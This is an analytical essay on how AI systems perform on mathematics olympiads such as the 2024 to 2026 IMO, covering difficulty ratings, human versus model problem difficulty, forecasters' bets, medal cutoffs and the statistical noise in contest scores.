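In Epoch AI's data, level 9 was the only level with no success. A score of 42 at the 2026 IMO would include a success at that level if one of the six problems has a MOHS rating of 40 or more. Evan Chen's ratings only go up to 2025, and his *IMO 2026 Solution Notes* (2026) gives solutions but no ratings, so neither source shows whether any of the problems was that hard.

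Earlier papers make it likely that a perfect score in 2026 included solving a level 9 problem. Chen rated at least one problem 40 or higher in 20 of the 25 IMOs from 2000 to 2024, and since 2006 only the 2015 paper has lacked one. A 2026 paper without a level 9 problem would have been unusually easy, and an easy paper would probably have produced more than seven perfect scores among 666 students.

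The best candidate is problem 3. Two players, Liu and Xiang, share a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points on it, then Xiang marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu first. For each n, contestants had to find the largest total length Liu can guarantee.

For n = 1 the answer is 2/3. Liu marks the stick so that the parts are 1/3 and 2/3 long. If Xiang cuts the longer part into x and 2/3 − x, with x at least 1/3, Liu takes x first, Xiang takes the piece of length 1/3 and Liu gets the rest, for a total of x + (2/3 − x) = 2/3. If Xiang cuts the shorter part instead, Liu starts with the piece of length 2/3 and gets at least that much. In general, Liu should make the parts proportional to 1, 2, 4, and so on up to 2^n, which guarantees

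2^n/(2^(n+1) − 1)

of the stick. Someone who works through a few small cases could well guess the pattern. Contestants also had to prove that Xiang can hold Liu to this amount however Liu marks the stick.

Chen's argument for that half compares sets of Liu's parts. The n + 1 parts form 2^(n+1) possible sets, each with a total length between 0 and 1, so two of these totals must differ by at most 1/(2^(n+1) − 1). Xiang can then cut those two sets to match each other, so that nearly everything falls into equal pairs and each player gets one piece of every pair. Liu's advantage is at most the difference left over.

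A more obvious plan is for Xiang to either halve the longest piece at each step or cut it to match the second longest. Chen mentions this as a common failed approach and gives a division into five parts for which every version of it fails. The plan is attractive enough that a contestant could spend hours on it.

The American team came second of 117, according to MAA's *Team USA Takes Second Place at 67th IMO* (2026). Its scores on problem 3, listed in the IMO's *Team Score Distribution*, were 7, 7, 4, 4, 4 and 1. These scores fit a rating of 40, at which no country should get full marks, but they don't prove it, because the team also dropped 14 points on problem 2. A rating of 50 is less likely, because all seven students with perfect scores solved problem 3, and Chen's limit for a 50 is about five solvers.

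One earlier level 9 solution can be identified without guessing the problem's rating. The four problems that Google DeepMind's systems solved in 2024 included problem 6, which Chen rates 40, or level 9 on Epoch AI's scale. The public Deep Think later failed ten times on the same problem. The chart omits this solution because it starts with the 2025 contests. The first level 9 solution therefore came from a specialised system with days to work, before general models were reliable even at level 6. The 2026 scores suggest that general models can now solve such problems too, within a time limit.

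### What forecasters expected

In November 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two prominent writers on AI risk, estimated AI's chances at the IMO. Christiano set out the terms of their bet a few months later in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest and working under its time limits would win gold at one of the IMOs from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests.

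Systems from Google and OpenAI reached gold-medal level in July 2025, the last year the forecast covered. The forecast's original terms followed the IMO Grand Challenge, a proposed competition that required developers to release their systems publicly before the contest, which neither company had done. But Yudkowsky had already objected to that condition and changed the forecast to be about whether the technical ability would exist by the end of 2025. A public prediction market on the question eventually resolved to yes, with Christiano's agreement.

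Yudkowsky's win was a modest one. They had agreed to compare the probabilities each had given to what happened. Since 16% is twice 8%, Yudkowsky gained one bit of credit, meaning that an observer who had trusted both equally should now give Yudkowsky's view twice the weight. Had there been no gold, Christiano would have gained much less:

log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

Christiano and Yudkowsky had both thought gold unlikely. Some onlookers' forecasts were more accurate. One commenter under the post gave 30%, and another said they had bet the prediction market down from 58% to 40%, which they thought was a good bet at the time. Christiano guessed that most people working in deep learning would agree with Yudkowsky and give a probability above 16%.

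Christiano's reasons have held up better than the 8% estimate. Christiano thought gold was a noisy test, because four or five solved problems can be enough and in some years several of the problems suit machines, but was more confident that the hardest problems would remain unsolved. In 2025 the systems won gold by solving five problems and failed the sixth, which Chen rates 50 for difficulty.

Christiano had fixed a rule in advance to avoid arguing afterwards about which problem was hardest. The designated problem would be problem 3 if problem 6 was geometry, or if problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics. Otherwise it would be problem 6. In 2024 problem 6 was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, so the designated problem was problem 3, which AlphaProof did not solve. If the rule had always named problem 6, AlphaProof would have solved the designated problem, though not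 within the time limit. Chen also rated problem 3 as harder, giving it 45 and problem 6 40.

Christiano had given the event a 4% chance of happening within four years, and it did not happen by 2025. It happened a year later, when several systems solved every problem. That doesn't refute his forecast, but he presumably had not expected the event so soon.

One commenter, who had been on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, another hard olympiad, pointed out that ordinary equation solvers could probably already do most IMO geometry once someone had translated the problems. A collection of narrow tools might then win gold in a lucky year without being able to do combinatorics. Something close to this happened in 2024, when the specialised systems solved the algebra, number theory and geometry problems but neither of the two combinatorics problems. The 2025 golds came from language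 models that wrote proofs in words, which hardly anyone in the thread seems to have considered.

Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal might raise their probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, or somewhat less if the system won without solving the hardest problems. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

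### What the contests still separate

IMO scores still separate the strongest models from weaker ones, but they no longer rank the strongest against each other. These are the average totals out of 42 that Hasan and colleagues found on the 2026 problems. They ran each model both in its developer's coding agent, a program that lets the model use tools and work in many steps, and in their own system, AutoFyn. AutoFyn makes the model start afresh in each round from saved notes and tries to refute its proofs.

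| Model | Developer's agent | AutoFyn |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 |

The lower three models had three runs in each system, and none of these 18 runs solved problem 3. A model that doesn't solve it can score at most 35, plus any partial credit, and Opus 4.8 came very close to 35 in AutoFyn. Nvidia's system got one point on problem 3. So for models of about this strength, much of the difference between gold and a perfect score is due to a single problem, and next year's exam may not have one like it.

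The software around a model can matter as much as the model. GLM 5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), scored well below the gold cutoff in one system and above it in another, AutoFyn, where its score was 11.3 points higher. Hasan and colleagues say they can't tell what caused the gain. The two systems differ in how long they run, which tools they offer and whether the model can look things up.

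Cost varies far more than scores do. Nvidia's system began each problem with 384 attempts at a proof, from three versions of the same model and eight different prompts. Sixteen automated judgments then had to be unanimous before it accepted a proof. If none passed, it revised the best attempts and tried again, for up to eight rounds. It had generated about 707 million tokens by the time it had found all six of the proofs it submitted. One solution to each problem from Claude Opus 5, at the limit of 256,000 tokens, adds up to about 1.5 million, or some 460 times fewer, for a higher score. (The comparison is slightly unfair to Nvidia, since Anthropic had to rerun one attempt that hit the limit.)

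More computing power would not have helped Nvidia much. The four correct proofs were ready within 76 minutes and the other two submissions within 100, after which the system made no further progress before the 4.5-hour deadline. The full run used 4,800 GPU-hours, the equivalent of running more than 500 chips through both exam sessions. When the team let the system continue, it found a better attempt at problem 6 after nearly eight and a half hours, and independent mathematicians gave that attempt 4 out of 7. Its attempt at problem 3 did not improve.

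At the other extreme, *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, by the coding-agent company Cline, advertised an IMO gold for a few cents. Cline ran each model several times and kept the best score on each problem, but the listed price covers only the best run, and a user would have to pay for all of them. Even if the true cost were a hundred times higher, it would be only $12 for a result that no system had achieved at any price before July 2025.

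Reliability is harder to see in the published scores. Official entries and the human-marked solutions from Opus 5 include one submission per problem, so they don't show how consistently a model solves each one. AIME averages like those on Wizwand's list don't show whether a model loses its last few points because it never solves one problem or because it occasionally slips on many.

Epoch AI has largely moved on from competition problems. Its overview page, *AI in math*, lists a May 2026 newsletter titled "RIP classic reasoning benchmarks" and, from September, a new test of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. All of them were still unsolved in August, so there are no human scores for comparison.

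## Whether models find the same problems hard as people do

The contest scale's second assumption is that its order holds for models as well as for people. There is good evidence for the weakest version of this, that models score lower, on average, from one contest to the next. A stronger version is that models find individual problems hard in the same order as people do, so that the problem most students miss is the one most models miss. The two orders match only loosely. The strongest version is that models find problems hard for the same reasons as people, which would mean that a model that solves one has overcome whatever stops people, but the reasons are often different.

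### Average accuracy by level

On HARP, Omni-MATH and Easy2Hard-Bench, accuracy generally fell as rated difficulty rose, with some small reversals between neighbouring levels. South Korea's university entrance exam, the CSAT, gave a similar result with newly written questions. Each question is worth 2, 3 or 4 points, with harder questions worth more. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on the 2026 Korean CSAT Mathematics Exam* (2025), models averaged between 93 and 97 out of 100 on the 2- and 3-point questions and 71 on the 4-point ones. The paper concludes that the human scale "transfers naturally to LLMs". Most 4-point questions require a short answer rather than a choice from five options, which could explain part of the drop, but scores were also lower on the 4-point questions that are multiple-choice.

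Models follow the human order of difficulty less reliably across different kinds of contest. In *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of model-written proofs, 83% of proofs were correct for 114 Putnam problems and 62% for the IMC, an international contest for university students, but only 32% for the shortlist of the Balkan olympiad, which is for school students. Many of the Putnam problems had been public for years, which may have helped the models. But MathArena found a similar gap on new papers, where models scored over 90% on the 2025 IMC and at most 38% on that year's IMO. In *Putnam-like dataset summary*, Bieganowski, Skiba and colleagues (2025) explain the gap by arguing that university contests rely on academic topics that models know well, while IMO problems often need more originality and fewer advanced methods.

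On problems with pictures, the order of difficulty can be reversed for models. *M3Kang* (2026) compares models with more than 68,000 students aged 10 to 18 who took the 2024 Kangaroo contest in Catalonia. Most models did better on picture problems at higher levels than at lower ones, and the trend was strongest for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower-level problems mainly test whether the solver can see what is in the picture. At higher levels, the picture accompanies a text, and the difficulty lies more in abstract reasoning.

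### The order of single problems

A model's average score can fall from one competition level to the next even if the order of difficulty within each level is completely different for models and people. Suppose a model solves nine of ten AMC problems and five of ten AIME problems. The AIME is harder for it, but the AMC problem it missed could be the one that nearly every student got right.

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RIDE*, gave 35 models 2,000 problems from DeepMath, a collection of hard mathematics problems, and used IRT to estimate each problem's difficulty from the results. The weakest model solved 13% of the problems and the strongest 95%. The estimated difficulties had a Spearman correlation of 0.34 with the problems' ratings on the AoPS scale. Spearman's measure compares two rankings and is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the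 other.

Kendall's measure, which counts pairs, is easier to interpret. It was 0.25, which means that in a random pair of problems with different ratings, the one rated harder was also harder for the models about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Li and colleagues also averaged the models' accuracy at each AoPS level. These averages should be much less noisy, but their Kendall correlation with the level was only −0.51. With ten levels, the correlation would have this value if accuracy was lower at the higher level in 34 of the 45 pairs and higher in the other 11. Levels with few problems could be out of order by chance.

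The correlation of 0.34 may be too low. The ratings are meant to measure difficulty for people, but no students took these problems, and language models apparently helped to assign the ratings. Errors in the ratings weaken the correlation. If the ratings correlated at 0.6 with how hard people find the problems, and the errors were unrelated to the models' results, a true correlation of 0.57 would show up as 0.34. DeepMath also contains few easy problems. Adding a few hundred AMC 8 questions would probably raise the correlation considerably, because they would be easy for both models and people.

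Poor ratings are probably not the whole explanation, because correlations are also low where real examinees have taken the test. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) compared the probability a model gave to the right option with how hard examinees found the question on two American medical exams. The correlation was at most 0.33 on one exam and 0.39 on the other. A pool of 35 models would probably do better than these single models, and medical questions depend more on memory than contest problems do.

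Models can predict which problems people find hard much better when they imitate people. *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) had models play whole classes of students of varying ability, then fitted an IRT model to the simulated answers. The resulting difficulty estimates correlated with real students' results on a national assessment at 0.75, 0.76 and 0.82 for grades 4, 8 and 12. But a simulated weak student gets a question wrong because the model predicts that a weak student would, so the results show what the model has learned about people. The same model might find every question easy when answering as itself.

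Whether models judge the same problems to be difficult as people do is a separate question. In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) asked 63 people and 12 models to rate AMC problems and variants of them, and many of the models agreed fairly well with the people. However, there were only 18 items, and one was the obviously easy "What is 28 + 13?"

Bieganowski and colleagues found that the order of difficulty for models did not fully match the human order on 96 new problems in the style of the Putnam, with 16 at each of six levels. Six models attempted every problem, and experts marked the solutions out of 10. The models clearly did worst at levels 5 and 6, but they did better at level 4 than at level 3 (p = 0.02). Bieganowski and colleagues suggest that people may overrate the difficulty of problems that need long calculations or a lot of knowledge, which models are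 very good at.

The evidence for this reversal is thin. The problem-writers set the levels by judgement, and no students took the problems. With five pairs of neighbouring levels to compare, a reversal with a p-value this low would turn up by chance about one time in ten. Level 3 also had eleven problems in analysis, the topic on which the six models scored lowest, with an average of 5.9 points, while level 4 had only seven. Bieganowski and colleagues themselves recommend treating levels 3 and 4 as a single medium group, because the order within such pairs isn't reliable at the real Putnam either.

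### What the probing study measured

One study seems to show much closer agreement. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, used 500 contest problems from Easy2Hard-Bench, with difficulty ratings based largely on students' results. They recorded the activations (the numbers a network computes internally) of 60 models reading each problem, then fitted linear probes to predict the ratings from weighted sums of these numbers. On problems not used in the fitting, the best probe's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the ratings. The best correlation was 0.58 for the grade-school problems of GSM8K, whose difficulty ratings come from other models' results.

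This doesn't contradict *RIDE*, whose correlation is about which problems models get wrong. A probe tests whether a model's activations contain information about a problem's rating, not whether the model can solve the problem. The activations could rank all 500 problems exactly as the students' results do, even if the model solved every one of them.

The 0.88 also comes from a much wider range of problems, from the AMC 8 to the Harvard-MIT tournament, so a probe can score well largely by recognizing the style of each contest. The gap between 0.88 and 0.58 doesn't show that models represent human difficulty better than model difficulty, though Lugoloobi and Russell argue that it does. The two figures come from different problems, and GSM8K problems are all fairly easy, which leaves less difference for a probe to find. A fair comparison would need both kinds of rating for the same problems.

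The probes seem to capture something connected with how a model works. Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the activations of a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in the probe's direction for easy problems. The model became more accurate on both easy and hard problems, wrote shorter answers and used more code. In one example, it had repeated a single word until it ran out of space, but after the shift it found the right answer. Shifting the activations can help a model that is stuck, but it doesn't show which problems the model will fail on.

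Training the same model further on mathematics made the probe for students' difficulty more accurate and the one for GSM8K less accurate. This may be because ratings based on models' results go out of date as models improve.

### Problem 1 of the 2025 IMO

The easiest problem of the 2025 IMO shows how the order of difficulty can differ between people and models. The points (a, b) with positive integer coordinates and a + b at most n + 1 form a triangle with n points along each side. For each n ≥ 3, contestants had to determine how many of n different lines covering all these points could be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle.

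The triangle has 3n − 3 points on its boundary. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them, so n such lines cover at most 2n. When n is 4 or more, 2n is less than 3n − 3, so at least one line must run along a side. Removing that line and the points on it leaves a triangle with n − 1 points along each side, n − 1 lines and the same number of sunny lines. Repeating this step reduces every case to n = 3.

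With six points and three lines, examples with 0, 1 and 3 sunny lines are easy to find, but exactly two sunny lines are impossible. Suppose the remaining line is vertical (the other directions work the same way). If it misses the column of three points, the two sunny lines have to cover that column, but each passes through at most one of its points. If it covers that column, three points remain, and no sunny line passes through two of them. The answer is therefore 0, 1 or 3 for every n, since adding sides back gives examples for larger triangles.

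Evan Chen's solution removes a side of the triangle in a single sentence. According to Epoch AI, the gold-medal systems from Google and OpenAI proved the same step with paragraphs of algebra. A person who draws the triangle can see at once that a smaller triangle remains. Epoch AI suspects that language models lack this spatial intuition and need extra time to find an algebraic argument instead.

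Le Duc and Liberti (2025), in *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, measured the effort involved. In their system, one copy of GPT-5 writes a proof, another looks for errors, and the first then revises it, for up to 15 rounds. The table sets the number of rounds beside Chen's MOHS ratings and the lengths of the proofs, in words and symbols:

| Problem | MOHS rating | Rounds needed | Length of Chen's solution | Length of GPT-5's proof |
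|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 321 | 1,105 |
| 2 | 20 | 7 | 495 | 490 |
| 3 | 25 | 3 | 320 | 604 |
| 4 | 15 | 6 | 599 | 690 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 434 | 434 |
| 6 | 50 | Not solved | 639 | None |

Among the five solved problems, the easiest for people took the most rounds and the hardest took the fewest. The Spearman correlation between the difficulty rating and the number of rounds is −0.67. If problem 6 is counted as the hardest for both people and AI, the correlation rises to 0.06.

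Six problems can't establish a general pattern, and another run might have needed different numbers of rounds. Le Duc and Liberti considered the five proofs correct, but they had checked only the proof for problem 3 in Lean and warned readers not to rely on any of the paper's proofs yet. They had also given the system special rules for plane geometry, telling it to use complex numbers on problem 2, which may have encouraged it to use algebra on problem 1 too.

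MathArena's tests support part of the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the public models tested, solved problem 3 in at least one of four tries, but no public model solved problem 1. Problem 3 concerns functions on the positive integers that satisfy a divisibility condition for every pair of numbers. Substituting primes is a natural thing to try, and it leads to the solution. But problem 2 was harder than problem 1 for the models MathArena tested, the reverse of Le Duc and Liberti's order.

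### AlphaProof and problem 6 of the 2024 IMO

The opposite case is problem 6 of the 2024 IMO, which almost no contestant solved and AlphaProof did. It concerns functions f on the rational numbers such that, for every x and y, at least one of these equations holds:

f(x + f(y)) = f(x) + y

f(f(x) + y) = x + f(y)

Contestants had to find the largest number of different values that f(r) + f(−r) can take for such a function. The answer is 2.

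People usually start by proving general facts about f. If y = x, both equations become f(x + f(x)) = x + f(x). If f(a) = f(b), setting x = a and y = b makes the left side of the first equation f(a + f(a)), which equals a + f(a), and the right side f(a) + b, so a = b. The second equation gives a = b in the same way, so f never takes the same value twice. The later steps are harder but of the same kind.

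According to Epoch AI, AlphaProof instead applied the condition repeatedly and worked through the cases. Each application leaves two possibilities, so ten applications can produce up to 1,024 combinations, though many may quickly lead to a contradiction. Lean checked the proof, so it is valid, but contestants would not want to write it out. The organisers' marking guide contains seven different solutions, none of them similar to AlphaProof's.

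Chen's rating of 40 reflects how hard it is for a person to find the right general facts in an exam. AlphaProof didn't need most of those facts, so its success is weak evidence that it could find such facts on another problem rated 40.

### Where the differences come from

Models are trained on far more mathematics than any student has read. Problem 3 of the 2025 USAMO is related to Gabriel graphs, which the organisers probably didn't expect any contestant to recognise. Several models recognised the connection but still couldn't solve the problem. When a known theorem does settle a problem, as with problem 6 of the 2007 IMO, the human difficulty rating can be far too high for a model.

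Models also carry out calculations that would take a student too long. In geometry, they tend to set up coordinates and work through pages of equations, whereas people look for a useful extra line or a pair of similar triangles. *Strategy Executability in Mathematical Reasoning* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model solutions to 4,895 competition problems and found the same preference. Human solutions used symmetry, invariants and added constructions more, while model solutions relied more on algebra and coordinates. The difference was largest in geometry and much smaller in algebra and number theory. These findings describe the written solutions better than the thinking behind them, because a polished human solution doesn't always show how its author found it.

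Liang and colleagues then gave individual strategies to two small models as hints. Case analysis and coordinates often helped more when the hint came from a model's solution, while similar triangles and prime factorisation helped more when it came from a person's. A hint that makes a problem easy for a student may therefore not help a model much.

Combinatorics problems often require a new idea but little knowledge, so models can rely less on known methods. In problem 5 of the 2024 IMO, a snail called Turbo has to cross a board of 2,024 rows from top to bottom. Every row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, no column contains more than one, and Turbo must start again after meeting a monster. Turbo can always reach the bottom within three attempts, despite the number of rows.

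Turbo uses the first attempt to find the monster in the second row. The rest of that monster's column must be safe, so Turbo only has to get around the monster and into the square below it. There is a way around on each side, and the single monster in the third row can block only one of them. If the first monster is at the edge of the board, Turbo needs a different strategy. Epoch AI's writer gave the problem to o4-mini 100 times, and it failed every time. A model with a 3% chance of solving the problem on each attempt would have only about a 5% chance of failing all 100.

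Wording can also make a problem harder for a model without making it noticeably harder for a person. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-72B correctly worked out the number of games in a table tennis tournament but failed when they restated the problem more formally, with letters for the numbers of left- and right-handed players. Across a group of such changes, which they assumed would not affect people, accuracy fell from 80% to 69% even on the easiest problems. Some of the original problems may have been in the models' training data, which would also produce a drop in accuracy.

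### Which differences remain in 2026

Inventive combinatorics is no longer out of reach for the best systems, whose perfect scores at the 2026 IMO included problem 3, the game with the stick. The weaker models in Hasan and colleagues' tests never solved it, which could mean that combinatorics is still where weaker models fail first. But students also found problem 3 very hard, so this result doesn't show whether the models failed for a different reason than the students did.

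The models' preference for calculation has lasted longer, and it still appeared in their geometry proofs for the 2026 USAMO. Because proofs by calculation can earn full marks, weak spatial reasoning may now slow the best models rather than lower their scores. It is less clear how well these models read pictures, because *M3Kang*'s clearest reversal involved Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Most of the models in *RIDE* and the medical study also date from 2025 or earlier, although both studies appeared in 2026.

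Comparing the orders also gets harder as models improve. If a model solves all six problems every time, its scores don't rank them. Researchers can still compare the number of attempts, the tokens used or, as Le Duc and Liberti did, the rounds of revision. These measures sometimes rank the problems differently, and some depend as much on the software around the model as on the problem.

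## What a contest score or a medal measures

A model that fully solves four of the six IMO problems scores 28 out of 42. That total doesn't show which four problems the model solved or whether it would solve them again, though the third assumption behind the contest scale is that the total shows how far up the order of difficulty the model can go. News reports often give only the medal.

### How the IMO sets the gold cutoff

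The IMO has no fixed standard for gold. The Jury chooses the cutoffs after the marking, aiming for a 1:2:3 ratio of gold, silver and bronze. Myers (2026), in *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*, quotes the rule that at most half of the contestants may get a medal unless two-thirds of the Jury vote to exceed that limit. Since 2015, Jury members have voted on the numbers of medals without seeing the corresponding scores, which makes it harder for them to favour their own students.

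The cutoffs therefore vary a lot from year to year. According to the figures in the IMO's *Results*, four complete solutions and nothing else, for 28 points, would have earned gold in 2021, bronze in 2022 and silver in 2024. From 2000 to 2026 the gold cutoff ranged from 24 to 35, and 28 points were enough for gold in only 7 of those 27 years. In 1987 gold required a perfect score, which 22 students achieved.

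These changes make sense for students, who earned 28% of the available points on average in 2021 and 48% in 2022, so 28 points was a much better result in 2021 than in 2022. For a model, the adjustment is fair only if the papers that students find hard are also hard for the model. Before the 2025 contest, Greg Burnham, who writes about AI and mathematics for Epoch AI, called medals "a fickle metric" for this reason.

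The next table compares the last three contests. The 2026 cutoffs come from the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2026 results* (2026), and the number of gold medals that year comes from Myers.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, silver and bronze cutoffs | 29, 22, 16 | 35, 28, 19 | 29, 23, 16 |
| Gold medals | 58 of 609 contestants | 72 of 630 | 55 of 666 |
| Usual minimum for gold | Four solutions and 1 point | Five solutions | Four solutions and 1 point |
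| Hardest problems | 3, 5 and 6 | 6 | 2, 3 and 6 |

The 2024 IMO was a somewhat unlucky test for AlphaProof. Evan Chen rated problems 3, 5 and 6 at 45, 35 and 40 on the MOHS difficulty scale. Problems 3 and 5 were both combinatorics, the subject AI systems were worst at, and according to Burnham only three of the previous ten IMOs had two combinatorics problems that hard.

There are no MOHS ratings for 2026, but the IMO's published team results show which problems students lost points on. Each team of six could earn up to 42 points on each problem.

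| Team in 2026 | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First place | 42 | 35 | 35 | 42 | 42 | 36 |
| United States (second) | 42 | 28 | 27 | 42 | 38 | 30 |
| United Kingdom (equal eighth) | 42 | 19 | 8 | 42 | 41 | 11 |
| 57th place | 39 | 6 | 1 | 32 | 15 | 1 |

Problem 2 decided many of the medals. Only two of the six British students solved it, and they were the two who won gold. One of them reached the gold cutoff exactly, with full marks on problems 1, 2, 4 and 5 and one point on problem 6. Nvidia's system solved the same four problems and scored one point more.

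Problem 2 was a geometry problem about a triangle and the midpoints of two of its sides (IMO, 2026). AI systems had been solving olympiad geometry since 2024, mostly by calculation. If the gold cutoff was lower because students struggled with this problem, gold was probably easier for a machine that year than one would expect from the cutoff of 29.

At the 2025 IMO, 46 students scored exactly 35, as did the systems from Google and OpenAI. A cutoff of 36 would have left only 26 golds among 321 medals, far too few for the 1:2:3 ratio of gold to silver to bronze, so the Jury set the cutoff at 35 and awarded 72 golds. If fewer students had scored 35 and more had scored just above it, the same AI proofs could have earned silver.

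One lost point on any of the five proofs would also have meant silver, so the medal depended on the marking. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* describes company representatives with laptops at that year's closing party, asking coordinators to mark AI solutions on the spot. By contrast, coordinators mark students' proofs using a confidential scheme and discuss the marks with team leaders and other coordinators. The IMO later confirmed Google's score, but OpenAI recruited former medallists to mark its proofs.

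### The dispute over the 2025 gold medals

Burnham's article for Epoch AI after the contest argued that the gold medals had revealed little about progress. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A contest shows a new level of ability only if a system solves a problem harder than the ones AI could already solve.
2. AI could already solve problems rated 30. Google had announced in May 2025 that its Deep Think model had solved a USAMO problem with that rating, and AlphaProof had solved an IMO problem rated 40 the year before.
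3. The five problems that the gold-medal systems solved have ratings of 5, 20, 25, 15 and 15.
4. The remaining problem has a rating of 50, far above anything AI had solved, so failing it rules out only extremely rapid progress.
5. The results therefore fit almost any limit between "medium" and "brutal", and nobody can tell from them whether the new systems could do more than the old ones.

Burnham attributes this to bad luck with the exam paper. Only one other IMO since 2000 had five or more problems rated 25 or below, and only two others had a problem rated 50.

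He also read the solutions to look for anything interesting that the ratings didn't show. Problem 2 takes a lot of tedious work, and the obvious approach works on problems 3, 4 and 5. Problem 6 is different. It asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2,025 × 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in every row and column. If the uncovered squares lie along a diagonal, covering the rest of each row with strips takes 4,048 tiles. The best arrangement takes only 2,112, and apparently no language model found that number, let alone a proof.

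Burnham's argument relies on ratings of how hard the problems are for people, which don't closely match how hard they are for models. No public model had solved Problem 1, though it was rated only 5, so solving it was new for a language model. Burnham may be right that the experimental systems just needed longer to find an algebraic proof, but then his support comes from his reading of the proofs rather than from the rating.

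Burnham himself gives the best counterargument. The experimental systems could submit only one solution per problem, and all five solutions were free of logical gaps. A system with a 70% chance on each problem would get all five right only 17% of the time. It would need about an 87% chance on each to have an even chance of getting all five right.

Public models scored far below this. MathArena gave them generous help by choosing each of a model's four entries per problem through a knockout tournament among 32 of the model's own solutions. Even with this help, they scored below 40%, according to *MathArena*. Burnham counts one of Gemini 2.5 Pro's entries as a solution to problem 3, but the mathematician Emily Riehl says in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* that the public models produced no completely correct solution.

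Riehl objects that a system may write many solutions and submit only the one it rates highest, as if several students had worked separately and then pooled their results. Students would probably score higher too if they could do that. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said that the IMO could not validate the companies' methods, how much computing they had used or whether people had been involved.

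This makes the comparison with students unfair, but the reliability is still interesting. Writing a hundred proofs helps only if the system can pick out a correct one, and no program can check proofs written in ordinary prose. Burnham thought this ability could matter well beyond mathematics, wherever experts recognise good work but can't easily specify it. An OpenAI researcher said the company's model detected that it had no correct answer to problem 6. If so, it did something models had almost never done on the USAMO four months earlier.

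Another reply is that the systems were general-purpose language models, whereas AlphaProof could only do mathematics, and only in Lean. Before the contest, Burnham wrote that a silver or gold medal from a language model would show real improvement at proofs but have limited relevance. Afterwards he treated the improvement as incremental, partly because a professor at UCLA reported getting a gold-level result from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro by adding software around it, without further training. If that report is correct, a released model already had much of the ability and needed only a better way of using it.

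Burnham's own forecast is harder to reconcile with the claim that little was learned. He had given a 60% chance that at least one language model would solve three problems, but only a 5% chance that one would solve problem 3 or 6 or produce a really creative solution. Two language models then solved five problems each, including problem 3.

Part of the surprise came from the exam itself. In making a forecast about "problem 3", Burnham assumed that problem 3 would be hard, and this one was rated 25. If he had forecast whether a language model would solve anything rated above 30, the 2025 IMO would have left the question open, which is the point of his later article. He was right that the medals were little evidence of the hardest problem these systems could solve. But someone who had expected three solved problems did learn that language models could write correct proofs far more dependably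 than before.

### How much of a score is luck

The AIME I and II together have 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. If a model solves a proportion p of all problems of this kind, its score on n randomly chosen ones has a standard error, or typical error due to chance, of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

For a model with 90% accuracy on 30 problems, the standard error is √(0.09/30), or about 5.5 percentage points. A model that gets 27 of the 30 right could plausibly have a true accuracy between 74% and 97%.

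Comparing two models on the same paper removes some of the luck, because both get the same easy and hard problems. Only the problems that one model solves and the other misses help show which is better. Suppose one model scores 28 out of 30 and another scores 26, and they differ on four problems, of which the first solves three and the second solves one. Two equally good models that differed on four problems would split them at least this unevenly, in either direction, 10 times in 16. A lead of nearly seven percentage points can therefore be almost no evidence that one model is better.

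MathArena's four runs per problem reduce only the error from run-to-run variation. If a model has a 90% chance of solving each problem, averaging four runs halves the standard error to 2.7 points. If it always solves the same 90% of problems and never solves the rest, every run gives the same result and the standard error stays at 5.5 points. This remaining error comes from which problems the contest happened to include, and only more problems can reduce it.

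The formula slightly overstates how much AIME scores vary, because the organisers arrange each paper from easy problems to hard ones every year instead of picking problems at random. Consider a model that always solves the first twelve problems of each paper and has an even chance on each of the last three. It also averages 90%, but its single-run scores vary by about 4.1 percentage points instead of 5.5.

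With six problems, luck can easily change the medal. A hypothetical system at the 2025 IMO might have an 87% chance of solving each of the first five problems, no chance on problem 6 and no partial credit. It would solve all five and win gold about half the time. About 37% of the time it would solve four and get silver, at exactly the cutoff of 28, and about 11% of the time it would solve three and get bronze. People who each saw a different one of these results would therefore describe the same system differently.

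### Reliability and capability

Epoch AI put GPT-5's failures on the four hardest AIME problems of 2025, where it scored 69%, down to slips rather than inability. If GPT-5 had a 69% chance on every problem of that level, and the attempts were independent, its pass@4 would be

1 − 0.31⁴ ≈ 0.99

so that a model which fails nearly a third of the time would be able to solve practically everything.

However, an average of 69% can come about in other ways:

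| Chance of solving each problem in one attempt | Solved at least once in four |
|---|---|
| 69% on every problem | 99% |
| 95% on half of the problems, 43% on the other half | 95% |
| 100% on 69% of the problems, 0% on the rest | 69% |

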